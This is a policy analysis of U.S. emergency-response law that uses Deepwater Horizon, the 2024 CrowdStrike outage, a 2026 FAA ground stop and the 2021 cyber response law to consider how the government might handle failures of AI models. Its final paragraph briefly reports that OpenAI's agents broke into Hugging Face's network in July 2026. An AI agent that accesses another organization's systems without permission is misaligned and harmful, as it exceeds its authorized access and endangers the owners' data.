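The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires the responsible party, usually the owner or operator of the ship or facility that spilled the oil, to take part in the cleanup as well as pay for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the responsible party can be liable for cleanup costs, damage to natural resources, and economic losses such as lost profits and earnings. It can avoid liability only through a few defenses, such as an act of war, but the law caps the amount it owes under some conditions.

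The Act also gave the President broad power to direct federal, state and private cleanup work. In 1991 Bush delegated that power to the department that houses the Coast Guard, which passed it on to officers in the field. An officer who arrives at a spill therefore already has the authority to give the company orders.

Under the National Contingency Plan, a federal regulation that dates from 1968, a federal on-scene coordinator leads a joint command that includes the state and the company. For coastal spills, the coordinator comes from the Coast Guard. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* (2023) notes that state and local officials near a spill are generally the first responders and can call for federal attention if they need more resources. Once the coordinator takes over, state and local governments help with a federal operation, whereas after a hurricane the federal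 government helps with theirs.

Money to respond to a spill is available before anyone has settled who was at fault. Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 and financed it mainly with a tax on each barrel of oil. The fund can provide up to $150 million a year without a new vote in Congress. It pays for the federal response and certain claims, and the government then recovers the money from the company. Oil companies must plan for spills and arrange crews and ships in advance, and by design the government keeps little cleanup equipment of its own.

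### Eighty-seven days in the Gulf

On 20 April 2010 an explosion hit the Deepwater Horizon, a rig working on BP's Macondo well 45 miles offshore. The rig sank two days later. Oil then poured from the wellhead, 5,000 feet down, until 15 July. The government estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels.

Rear Admiral Mary Landry of the Coast Guard became the on-scene coordinator in the days after the explosion. On 29 April the federal government declared the first "Spill of National Significance," a category for spills that need extraordinary coordination. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Spills of national significance* assigns that decision to the Commandant of the Coast Guard for coastal waters and to the head of the Environmental Protection Agency inland. On 1 May, in Marine Link's *Homeland Security May 1 Briefing, Oil Spill Response* (2010), the commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, said he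 would be the National Incident Commander, a post nobody had held before.

Allen wrote in the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) that he kept a small staff in Washington for national questions. A unified area command ran the response across the Gulf, and five incident command posts ran the work along the coast. More than 47,000 people took part.

Only machines could reach the wellhead, and the government relied on BP and its contractors to supply them. Neither the company nor the government had planned adequately for a blowout at that depth. Allen issued 17 directives to BP about stopping the flow. Energy Secretary Steven Chu led a team of government scientists who joined BP's executives in daily briefings and told Allen whether the company's proposals were likely to work, so the government didn't have to rely on BP's judgment.

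Allen's power to direct BP came with his post as commandant, not his role as incident commander. He would have lost it when he stepped down as commandant on 25 May if Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano had not delegated it to him personally. He never received the related power to issue administrative orders.

### Governors and parish presidents

State and local officials in the Gulf knew the Stafford Act much better than the spill laws, and Hurricane Katrina had struck five years before. They expected to direct the response while Washington supported them. Louisiana declared emergencies in the affected parishes, its equivalent of counties, state officials told the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Many local leaders publicly rejected the federal lead, and some ran their own operations. BP made this easier by giving money directly to local governments. Allen thought some of their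 methods would not work and could do long-term harm to the coast.

The public's distrust of BP added to the problem. The law required the company to work alongside the government, but people saw BP crews on the beaches and concluded that BP was in charge. Allen called the combined effect the "political and social nullification" of the plan and blamed much of it on poor preparation. In 2002 he took part in a New Orleans exercise simulating a blowout roughly 80 miles from the Macondo site, but no mayors or parish presidents joined. No Cabinet-level officials took part in another national spill exercise in March 2010, a month before the explosion.

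Federal officials made concessions to state and local leaders. The White House held a daily call with the governors of the five Gulf states, which the plan did not provide for, and responders changed where they put floating barriers and skimming ships in response to the governors' requests. In late May, Allen assigned senior liaison officers to many of the local leaders. When Louisiana proposed sand berms and rock dikes to block the oil, a federal group had to evaluate 24 projects worth more than $500 million.

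Allen was assessing a response he had led, and others judged it more harshly. Staff of the national commission that investigated the spill called the cleanup confused, wasteful and often ineffective, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, and they criticized both Allen and Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal. They wrote that Allen saw his center mainly as a way to handle political and media inquiries. Allen's own report partly supports this, since he wrote that he first viewed his role as a "relief valve" for political pressure. Pace Environmental Notes' *Decision-Making within the Unified Command* (2010) adds that the commission's staff also found responders working outside the plan. Both accounts suggest that formally putting a federal official in charge does not make governors or parish presidents follow that official's lead.

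### Why there was no Stafford declaration

The Gulf states had a better legal case for a major disaster declaration than Alaska had, because the spill had started with an explosion. A declaration could have brought disaster unemployment assistance and crisis counseling. In July 2010 the Congressional Research Service also gave reasons for caution. FEMA can bill a person who caused a disaster only if the act was intentional, so if BP had merely been negligent, taxpayers might have had trouble recovering their costs. FEMA would have appointed its own coordinating officer alongside the Coast Guard's.

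Some politicians objected to a disaster declaration on principle. A spokesman for Representative Joseph Cao of Louisiana told Mother Jones (2010) that Cao had not pressed for one because BP, not taxpayers, should pay. A supporter of a declaration replied in the same article that the government could provide aid and still make BP pay, citing the Labor Department, which had sent $27 million to help Gulf workers and planned to bill BP. The President made no declaration, and FEMA mostly lent staff for communications and community relations.

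By 19 September 2010, BP had spent more than $9.5 billion on the response and had put another $20 billion into a trust for claims and environmental damage. A federal team oversaw more than $875 million in payments on claims from over 200,000 people, businesses and public bodies. BP and the other responsible parties eventually paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. The federal fund had covered only about $580 million by September 2010, but Congress still had to loosen the fund's borrowing limit to keep cash available. The fund could spend at most $1 billion on any one spill, about a tenth of what BP spent on the response in five months. If BP had gone bankrupt, the government would have needed far more money than Congress had set aside.

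The system also left gaps in consequence management. People wanted mental health care, long-term health monitoring and tests to show that seafood was safe to eat. The Act concentrates on removing oil and compensating for damage, so Allen's staff had to improvise.

### Allen's warning

Allen worried most about what would have happened if a hurricane had hit the Gulf that summer. The storm could have carried oil inland, and a Stafford declaration would have put two systems to work in the same place, with the Coast Guard directing BP and FEMA supporting the governors. Officials would have had to decide who would remove oily wreckage and whether BP or the disaster fund would pay. Allen wrote that the conflict "must be reconciled in law, policy, and doctrine."

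He found another overlap at the top, where Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security nearly the same role as the National Incident Commander. He recommended that the President appoint future incident commanders and that the necessary powers come with the post. He wanted to keep the federal lead, with mayors and parish presidents written into the spill plans and present at the exercises.

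Congress and the White House did only part of this. PPD-44, the 2016 directive on lead agencies, could not change the Oil Pollution Act or the Stafford Act. A defense law for fiscal 2023 raised the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund's limit to $1.5 billion per spill. In its 2026 account of Deepwater Horizon, the Congressional Research Service repeated Allen's warning without naming any law that had resolved the conflict. The tax that finances the fund ended on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). The lapse may not matter soon, because the fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 and had recently earned more in interest than it spent.

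### What an AI failure would share with a spill

The developer of a widely used AI model would be in much the same position as BP. If an update went wrong, the developer would have the engineers who understood the model and the controls to withdraw it, and a government team could not easily take over. Oil law deals with this by leaving the work to the company and giving a federal officer the power to direct it. Chu's scientists show that the government also needs enough expertise of its own to judge the company's plan.

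Settling liability beforehand could also speed up the response. If Cowper was right about Alyeska, a company that fears admitting fault may do nothing during the most critical hours. A legal duty to respond reduces that fear, because the company has to act whether or not it was to blame. Compensation for lost earnings would also reach people whom the Stafford Act serves poorly.

The resemblance is weaker for the harm itself. The oil came from a single well on the seabed, Macondo, and although it spread widely, it came ashore on coastlines for which the Coast Guard already had plans. An incident with no location would have no obvious place for a command post.

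No federal agency has a role in AI failures like the Coast Guard's role in oil spills. By 2010 the Coast Guard and its partners had used the National Contingency Plan on tens of thousands of spills over twenty years. A federal official responding to an AI failure might have to rely on persuasion alone.

The Oil Pollution Act also specifies in advance who must respond. With AI, one company might train the model, another might run it on its servers, a third might build it into a medical records system, and the hospital might choose the settings. Each could blame the others. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies. Proposals to place duties on AI developers would have to deal with these cases, and with developers too small to pay as BP did.

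The timing of an AI incident would also be different. The spill lasted 87 days, so the nine days the government took to declare it nationally significant mattered little. A developer might withdraw a bad update within hours, before the government had named a federal officer to direct the response. Hospitals and benefit offices could still need weeks to correct records and restore payments, and the oil spill system gives them little guidance on that work.

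## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, one software update failing everywhere

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. The failure did not involve AI, but it is the nearest real example of the kind of incident, not tied to any one place, that a bad AI update could cause. No federal agency had the power over CrowdStrike that the Coast Guard had over BP during the oil spill.

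### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on customers' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and starts early each time the computer boots. This lets it catch malicious software that launches before other programs do, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

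CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Several times a day, it also sends out small configuration files that describe newly discovered methods of attack. In July 2024 these files did not go through a staged release, and customers had little control over when they arrived. Falcon also uses AI models, but the company says the configuration files are separate from them.

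CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The definition of a detection feature introduced that February listed 21 pieces of data to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because they, like earlier files that used the feature, accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the sensor never had to read it. The file of 19 July required a specific value in the 21st position, so the sensor tried to read data that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending these files to a small group of computers first, which would probably have exposed the error before it spread.

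CrowdStrike released the file at 12:09 a.m. Eastern time and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that were switched off during that period were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were much larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

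CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The standard repair, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes it, was to start each machine in safe mode, a restricted way of running Windows, and delete the file. An organization's IT staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless they could automate it. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) instead reports that most customers only had to reboot and let the corrected file install itself. Both accounts could be true of different machines, but CrowdStrike's later *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) supports GeekWire's. It reports that repairs were manual at first and that the company introduced automated methods on 22 July. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and released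 a repair tool that ran from a USB drive, which someone still had to plug in. About 97% of the affected type of sensor were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

### Flights, hospitals and 911 calls

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, kept its systems working, but the airlines' systems failed and they canceled thousands of flights. The effects on hospitals varied, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024), and some could not keep appointments. Microsoft's cloud service in the central United States had failed separately the day before, for about half a day, which makes it harder to tell which outage caused a particular problem.

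The outage affected emergency services differently from place to place. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that 911 callers in Phoenix got through, but staff had to write down their details by hand. Alaska's state troopers and the police in Middletown, Ohio, told people to dial other numbers because 911 was not working properly. Police in Columbus, Ohio, could not look up license plates from their cars. In Ocean City, Maryland, the outage affected alarms that call the fire department automatically.

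New Hampshire came closest to losing 911 altogether. At about 1 a.m., its operators could see incoming calls and phone numbers but could not answer, so they called back 49 people. The state switched to a backup process at 3:30 a.m. and was back to normal an hour later. Its 911 director, Mark Doyle, said in Communications Daily's *Global IT Outage Affected 911 Systems, Broadcasters, Nielsen* (2024) that his staff worked out the cause by noticing that organizations around the world had the same symptoms. He said he had thought the system had enough backups until it met a problem the state could not control.

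There are conflicting estimates of the damage to 911 service. Harriet Rennie-Brown of the National Association of State 911 Administrators said that authorities in roughly half the states had heard of trouble with dispatch computers, but that calls were getting through as far as she knew. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Sheriffs Guidance on 911 Service Outages* (2024) counted fewer than five agencies with outages and denied that the failure was harming the nation's dispatch systems. The two counts are compatible if a few centers in each of many states had problems. But the association's broader denial is hard to accept, given what happened in New Hampshire and Phoenix. New Hampshire could call people back only because the telephone networks kept working.

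### The first twelve hours

The table lists events from that night and morning in Eastern time. Its sources are CrowdStrike's own record, Communications Daily, the trade site MeriTalk (for the FAA), Foden-Vencil's *Global CrowdStrike outage affects Portland tech systems* (2024), and two public notices, both titled *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024). One notice is from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, and the other is from MS-ISAC, which passes cyber warnings to state and local governments.

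| Eastern time, 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:09 a.m. | CrowdStrike sends out the file |
| About 1 a.m. | New Hampshire's operators can no longer answer 911 calls |
| 1:27 a.m. | CrowdStrike withdraws the file |
| 3:30 a.m. | New Hampshire switches to its backup |
| Just before 6 a.m. | The FAA says several airlines have asked it to hold their flights on the ground |
| About 6 a.m. | The mayor of Portland, Oregon, declares an emergency |
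| 11:30 a.m. | CISA publishes its first alert |
| 12:30 p.m. | MS-ISAC sends the alert to state and local governments |

The first people to notice the failure were those whose computers had crashed. Iowa's governor's office said that the state's security center identified the faulty update at 12:30 a.m. and applied its own temporary fix at 1:04 a.m., before CrowdStrike had an official one. The office credited this quick work with limiting the damage to about 1,400 servers and 3,300 workstations, less than a fifth of the executive branch's devices. That may overstate the effect of the fix. If those are Iowa times, CrowdStrike withdrew the file three minutes before the state identified it, so the fix could have sped up repairs but could not have prevented many crashes.

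Governments at every level were passing on what CrowdStrike had told its customers. CISA issued its first public alert ten hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the update and seven hours after New Hampshire's 911 system had returned to normal. In it, CISA confirmed that the cause was not an attack and referred customers to CrowdStrike for instructions. The advisory from California's state cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC's *CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor Defect* (2024), cites CrowdStrike's statement and press reports.

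*JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), published by CISA, credits the agency with enabling a "swift, coordinated response" and says that it held online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies. This self-assessment mostly concerns federal networks. Outside the federal government, the agency's warnings about fraud probably helped more. Criminals were posing as CrowdStrike, registering lookalike web addresses and distributing a malicious file disguised as help, and CISA published updates about them for a week.

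The White House assessed the effects on federal systems, infrastructure and public safety. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, did the same for 911. The Congressional Research Service's account names no lead federal agency of the kind PPD-44 provides for. It also notes that the FCC has limited authority over IT companies whose products connect to 911 systems. FEMA reported no harm to lifesaving work. But it closed its disaster recovery centers in West Virginia for the day because of the outage and asked survivors to telephone instead (FEMA, 2024).

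### Portland's emergency declaration

Portland's mayor, Ted Wheeler, declared an emergency at about 3 a.m. local time, four and a half hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the file. The City of Portland's *Mayor Wheeler Issues Emergency Declaration Due to Computer Impacts from Windows-Crowdstrike* (2024) lists the affected systems, including servers in the city's data centers, employees' computers, remote access and emergency communications. According to 1190 KEX's *Portland's 911 System Goes Manual During Outage* (2024), the declaration allowed "immediate response and resources" to restore them.

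By then, 911 staff were already logging calls by hand instead of using the dispatch computer. Shad Ahmed, the city's emergency management director, said that 911 calls were never interrupted. This is consistent with KGW's *Portland mayor declares state of emergency due to CrowdStrike outage*, which reports that the mayor's office first announced a disruption to emergency communications and later clarified that the dispatch center was still functioning. *Half the City of Portland's Systems Went Down* (Peel, 2024) reports that 266 of the city's 487 systems still had problems on Friday morning. Police and fire systems had come back first, and staff were moving on to less urgent ones.

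Any effect of the declaration itself is hard to identify. In its announcement, the city mentioned no contract, purchase or extra staff that depended on the declaration. Looser spending rules would help a city that needed to hire technicians at night, but the declaration could not get Portland a better repair than the one CrowdStrike was already offering every customer. Oakland, California, also lost systems to the update, and the City of Oakland (2024) likewise told residents that its 911 lines were open.

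### No sign of a Stafford request

Very probably no governor asked for a Stafford Act declaration over the outage. FEMA's *Daily Operations Briefing* (2024) for 21 July, two days after the outage, lists ten requests awaiting a decision. Nine are for storms and floods, and the tenth is Ohio's request over the East Palestine derailment, which had been waiting for more than a year. On 24 July FEMA reported four approvals, all matching storm requests on that list. A governor could still have applied later, but the Congressional Research Service, whose account of the outage runs to December 2024, mentions no request.

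The outage barely appears in the same briefing, which reports no new significant incidents and gives the status of FEMA's operations center as normal. The only sign of it is in a table of state emergency operations centers, where Delaware and Maryland are listed with the note "computer network disruptions."

Governors made no requests because a declaration would have helped little. An emergency declaration would have been legally possible, but it would mainly have reimbursed urgent public costs, and most systems were working again by the time a governor could have estimated those costs. Much of the loss fell on airlines and other companies that the program doesn't cover. Everybody needed people who could repair Windows computers, and FEMA had none to send.

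### What the Year 2000 preparations would have added

FEMA prepared for the consequences of the Year 2000 problem through a working group and a supplement to the federal response plan, while software owners corrected the code causing the problem.

Because the owners knew the date, they could test for the failure by setting a computer's clock forward. A county in 2024 had no date to prepare for, and it could not test a file that arrived without warning in the middle of the night. Even if a county had chosen to run an older version of the sensor, its computers might have crashed, because the file affected version 7.11, released that February, and all later versions.

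Emergency managers can plan for the consequences of a failure without knowing when it will happen, for example by working out how a 911 center would operate if its computers stopped tonight. New Hampshire needed about two and a half hours to start its backup process. A center that had recently practiced might have done it sooner, whatever had caused the failure. A plan could also name the agency that would collect reports and speak for the government when a widely used product fails. CISA did some of this in July 2024, but for most of the first morning, states had to rely on CrowdStrike, the news or their own technicians to find out what was wrong.

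In September 2024, a senior vice president of CrowdStrike told a House subcommittee that the company had introduced gradual rollouts and better testing since the outage. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could task federal experts with developing minimum standards for testing and releasing software updates.

### The ground stop of November 2026

On Friday, 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped every departing flight in the United States. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) reports that the trouble began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, and that the FAA ordered the stop at 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15. It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The first, in January 2023, lasted less than two hours and was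 caused by contract workers accidentally deleting files from a system that sends safety notices to pilots.

This time the failure was in communications at the regional centers that direct aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it involved all 22 centers, while Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said two areas of the country could still communicate normally. Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) reported in *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* that airlines had canceled 4,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000 by 7 p.m. Canada's air traffic system was unaffected.

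The official explanation of the ground stop is still incomplete. In The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026), Duffy blames overloaded switches and routers that produced inconsistent data. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. Both accounts could be right, since a bad update can overload equipment, but the failure would resemble CrowdStrike's only if an update caused it. Mullin said there had been no cyberattack and no connection with a Microsoft outage under way at the time. No official has linked the ground stop to AI, and the maker of an AI tool the FAA had begun using denied that its product was involved.

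The FAA was clearly in charge because it operates the network, employs the controllers and has the legal power to keep aircraft on the ground. Its technicians looked for the fault while Duffy explained it to the public, and Mullin spoke to reporters about the possibility of an attack. The FAA could halt traffic without a governor's request or a company's cooperation. An agency has this much control only when it runs the failing system itself, which would rarely be true of a commercial AI model.

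Even so, the FAA could not undo all the consequences. Airlines had to move aircraft and crews back into position, and cancellations continued into the next day. Some passengers who had just landed in Los Angeles and Austin waited on board because no gates were free. At Dallas Fort Worth, a woman traveling to a family emergency learned of the stop from her phone, while the sign at her gate still showed boarding in 16 minutes.

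### The objection that every harm is local

Someone could object that all of these incidents had locations. Every crashed computer was in some town, the 49 people whom New Hampshire called back had been trying to reach a particular 911 center, and the stranded passengers were at particular airports. On this view, local governments can respond to the harm where it occurs, as they would in any other disaster.

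The July 2024 outage is good evidence that ordinary plans mostly work for consequence management. Local staff answered calls without their computers, decided which services to restore first and repaired the machines. Responders did not need to know the cause before switching to paper, so an ordinary plan for losing a computer system would have covered most of the work. In November 2026, airlines and airport staff did the equivalent work.

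But local staff could do this partly because phones worked, most public safety systems were back within hours, and the failed computers belonged to the customers, so a city's technicians could start each machine and delete the file themselves. A county that uses an AI model on a company's servers could not make this kind of repair. The company could restore the service for all its customers without anyone visiting a machine, but until then the county could only work around the failure.

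The objection also equates local work with the bottom-up model, which is a rule about where help comes from when local work is not enough. In July 2024, a mayor could have asked the governor for a repair, and the governor could have asked the President, but all three would have had to wait for CrowdStrike. Only the company could find the error, withdraw the file and issue a correction. It sent instructions directly to customers, and CISA and MS-ISAC relayed them to states and towns hours later. The FAA had the equivalent role in the ground stop, and no county could have replaced it.

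As in the pandemic, mutual aid was of limited use because many organizations needed the same skills on the same morning, and a neighboring city could lend technicians only if its own computers were working. The most useful extra help came from engineers whom CrowdStrike and Microsoft sent to their customers. No public authority appears to have set priorities for these engineers, so if a 911 center and an airline had needed one at the same time, the companies would have decided which to help first.

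## The 2021 cyber law, a federal declaration that needs no governor

Cyberattacks have their own federal response system, separate from the Stafford Act. A 2016 presidential directive divides the work among agencies, and a 2021 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" and open a dedicated fund without a request from any governor. This declaration fits an incident without a location better than any other federal declaration because it requires neither an affected area nor physical damage. But Congress wrote the law with computer intrusions in mind, and many AI failures would not be intrusions.

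### Three agencies in the lead

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016. Where PPD-44 provides for one lead agency, PPD-41 divides the response to a serious cyber incident among three. The text, in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), assigns them these jobs:

- The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads threat response, which means pursuing the attacker. It investigates, collects evidence and looks for ways to disrupt the attack.
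- The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping the victim. It gives technical help, looks for other organizations with the same weakness and advises on recovery. CISA now does this work.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means analyzing the threat and pointing out what the government doesn't yet know.

Homeland Security and the FBI explained the directive by comparing a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters, according to Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41*.

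The directive also describes a fourth job, managing the effects on the victim's own operations, customers and workforce. This is the part of the directive closest to consequence management. A federal agency that is attacked does this for itself. When the victim is a private company, the federal government "typically will not play a role." A hospital that loses its records can therefore get federal help with its computers, but it has to look after its patients on its own.

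For a significant cyber incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which includes the three leads and any other agency whose sector is affected. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) sets out three ways to form one. The White House can order it through the National Security Council's senior committees or through the Cyber Response Group, a policy body that the President's cybersecurity coordinator chairs. Two or more agencies that regularly take part in the Cyber Response Group can request it. A coordination group must also form when a significant incident hits infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has already identified as capable of causing a regional or national catastrophe if it fails.

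None of these routes depends on a state. Agencies formed coordination groups after the SolarWinds intrusions came to light in December 2020, and again in March 2021 after attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Both campaigns hit organizations across the country, and no governor had to ask for a response. But a coordination group has no powers of its own, and each agency keeps control of its people and equipment.

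Under one of the directive's principles, federal responders generally leave it to the affected organization to notify other companies and the public. This makes sense for a robbed bank, but it would fit some AI failures badly. If someone tampered with a widely used model, the developer would be an affected organization too, and the decision about when to warn hospitals and benefit offices would start with the company that had the most to lose from the warning.

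The National Cyber Incident Response Plan turns the directive into a working guide for agencies, states and companies. It dates from 2016, before CISA, the office of the National Cyber Director and the 2021 law existed. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for an update, which CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) scheduled for the end of 2024. That December, CISA released the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment marked "pre-decisional." Comments closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, which still offered only the draft that August.

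### Colonial Pipeline and the fuel shortage

On 7 May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company's pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and carried roughly 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Colonial shut it down as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the line on 12 May. Deliveries took several more days to return to normal.

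The attack hit one company, but within days it caused fuel shortages in particular places. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and 71% of the gas stations in Charlotte, North Carolina, were out of fuel on 11 May. In Washington, D.C., 87% were out on 14 May. The shortage was worst in places that relied on the pipeline and had few other ways to get fuel.

President Biden made no Stafford declaration. On 9 May the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, declared a regional emergency for 17 states and the District of Columbia so tanker drivers could work longer than the rules normally allow. The agency's definition of an emergency included man-made events that interrupted essential supplies such as fuel, so a criminal attack on office computers could qualify. The Environmental Protection Agency relaxed its gasoline standards, and the Department of Homeland Security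 waived a shipping law so a foreign vessel could carry fuel between American ports.

Governors declared emergencies under their own powers, in North Carolina on 10 May, a day after the federal trucking order, and in Virginia and Georgia on 11 May. Georgia also suspended its tax on motor fuel.

Most of these orders suspended rules, and they cost the federal government very little. This suited the problem, because trucks and fuel were available but the rules limited how fast the trucks could move the fuel. Stafford reimbursements would not have helped drivers at empty gas stations. The orders could do nothing about the ransomware, which Colonial and the specialists it hired were working on.

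CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee on 11 May that Colonial had not contacted the agency and that the FBI had brought it in. Asset response depends on the victim wanting help or on another agency telling CISA about the incident.

An AI failure could be concentrated in particular places in the same way if it stopped the movement of something like fuel, water or freight. Governors' declarations and orders on trucking and fuel would then be useful within a day or two. A failure in software for medical records or benefit claims would not be concentrated in this way, and a governor would have fewer rules to suspend.

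### What the Secretary can declare

Congress passed the Cyber Response and Recovery Act in November 2021 as part of that year's infrastructure law. Senators had introduced the bill about two weeks before the Colonial Pipeline shut down, so it was not a reaction to the shutdown.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary may declare a significant incident after finding that a specific one has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that other available resources are probably insufficient to respond. A significant incident is one that results, or is likely to result, in "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. PPD-41 uses almost the same test. The law doesn't set a dollar figure per resident or require a map of eligible counties.

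The Secretary has to make the decision personally and must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's adviser on cybersecurity, but doesn't need the director's agreement. Geller (2026) reported on 19 November 2026, in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, that the current director was leaving after clashing with other officials over AI security. A vacancy probably wouldn't block a declaration, because the Secretary could consult an acting director.

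A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as necessary. The Secretary must publish the declaration within 72 hours, without naming any affected person or private company. That rule protects victims, but in an AI failure, hospitals would need some other announcement to learn which product to stop using.

The law does not cover incidents on national security systems or certain defense and intelligence systems. If an attack also hits civilian systems, the Secretary can still make a declaration for the civilian part.

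After a declaration, the head of CISA coordinates asset response across the federal government, and the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund becomes available. The fund can pay for technical help, such as analyzing malicious software, hunting for intruders and protecting networks, and for grants to cover new hardware, software or contract technicians. The Secretary can also arrange standby contracts with private specialists before an incident. These contracts may be the most useful provision for an AI failure, because people who can diagnose a faulty model are scarce and everyone would want them at once.

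Private organizations can receive this help directly. A for-profit hospital, which could not apply to FEMA's program during the pandemic, could get technicians or a grant from the cyber fund. The law sets no fixed share for states to pay, and CISA can provide help free of charge or ask for reimbursement.

But every example the law gives of how the fund can be used concerns computers. The list is not exhaustive, so a Secretary might read it more broadly, but the fund would not naturally pay for nurses' overtime, lost wages, or food for people whose benefits had stopped. The law also gives nobody the power to order a company to do anything. *Senate Report 117-257*, on the bill behind the law, describes the technical help and guidance in asset response as voluntary.

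### A fund that nobody seems to have touched

The fund is small. Congress authorized $20 million a year through fiscal 2028, but the infrastructure law provided money only for 2022 to 2026, a total of $100 million according to the *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States*. Each year, $50,000 of that goes to the department's inspector general, as OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* shows for fiscal 2026, which leaves $99.75 million. That would have been less than $12 for each of the 8.5 million computers that the CrowdStrike update crashed.

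Budget records suggest that the Secretary had never used the power by the fall of 2025. The White House budget office approves each agency's spending plan, and a file it approved on 30 September 2025 shows all $19.95 million of the 2023 money carrying over into the new fiscal year (OMB, 2025). OpenOMB, a website that republishes these files, shows the same for the 2022 and 2024 installments. A Secretary could in theory make a declaration and spend nothing, but that would make little sense because the law requires a finding that other resources are probably insufficient.

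That period included the ransomware attack of February 2024 on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the country. Pharmacies and hospitals in every state had trouble getting paid. The attack was malicious and had nationwide effects, so it probably met the definition. Most providers needed cash, and Medicare advanced payments to them under its own rules. The cyber fund would have been too small and poorly suited to covering that shortfall.

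Unless Congress extends it, the Secretary's authority to declare an incident ends on 15 November 2028, seven years after the law passed, according to the U.S. Code. The money expires on 30 September 2028, so for the last six weeks the Secretary could still declare an incident, but the fund would be empty.

The government also may not hear about an incident quickly. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law's final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so for now most private companies report to CISA only if they choose to.

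### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can declare a significant incident only if there is an "incident" to begin with. The 2021 law borrows its definition from a statute on the security of federal computer systems, the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. An occurrence is an incident if it does either of two things:

- it actually or imminently jeopardizes, "without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system; or
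- it amounts to a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

The words "without lawful authority" limit only the first alternative, so something that happens with permission can still be an incident if it breaks a security rule. The definition in PPD-41 does not mention lawful authority, and the directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to computer networks. A failure can therefore fall under the directive but outside the law. Agencies could then coordinate a response, but the Secretary could not open the fund.

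An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools rather than only producing text. If an agent breaks into another organization's network, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in clearly meets the definition because the network's owner gave no permission and the confidentiality and integrity of the data are threatened. The definition doesn't require a human attacker or intent, so it doesn't matter whether the agent was following instructions.

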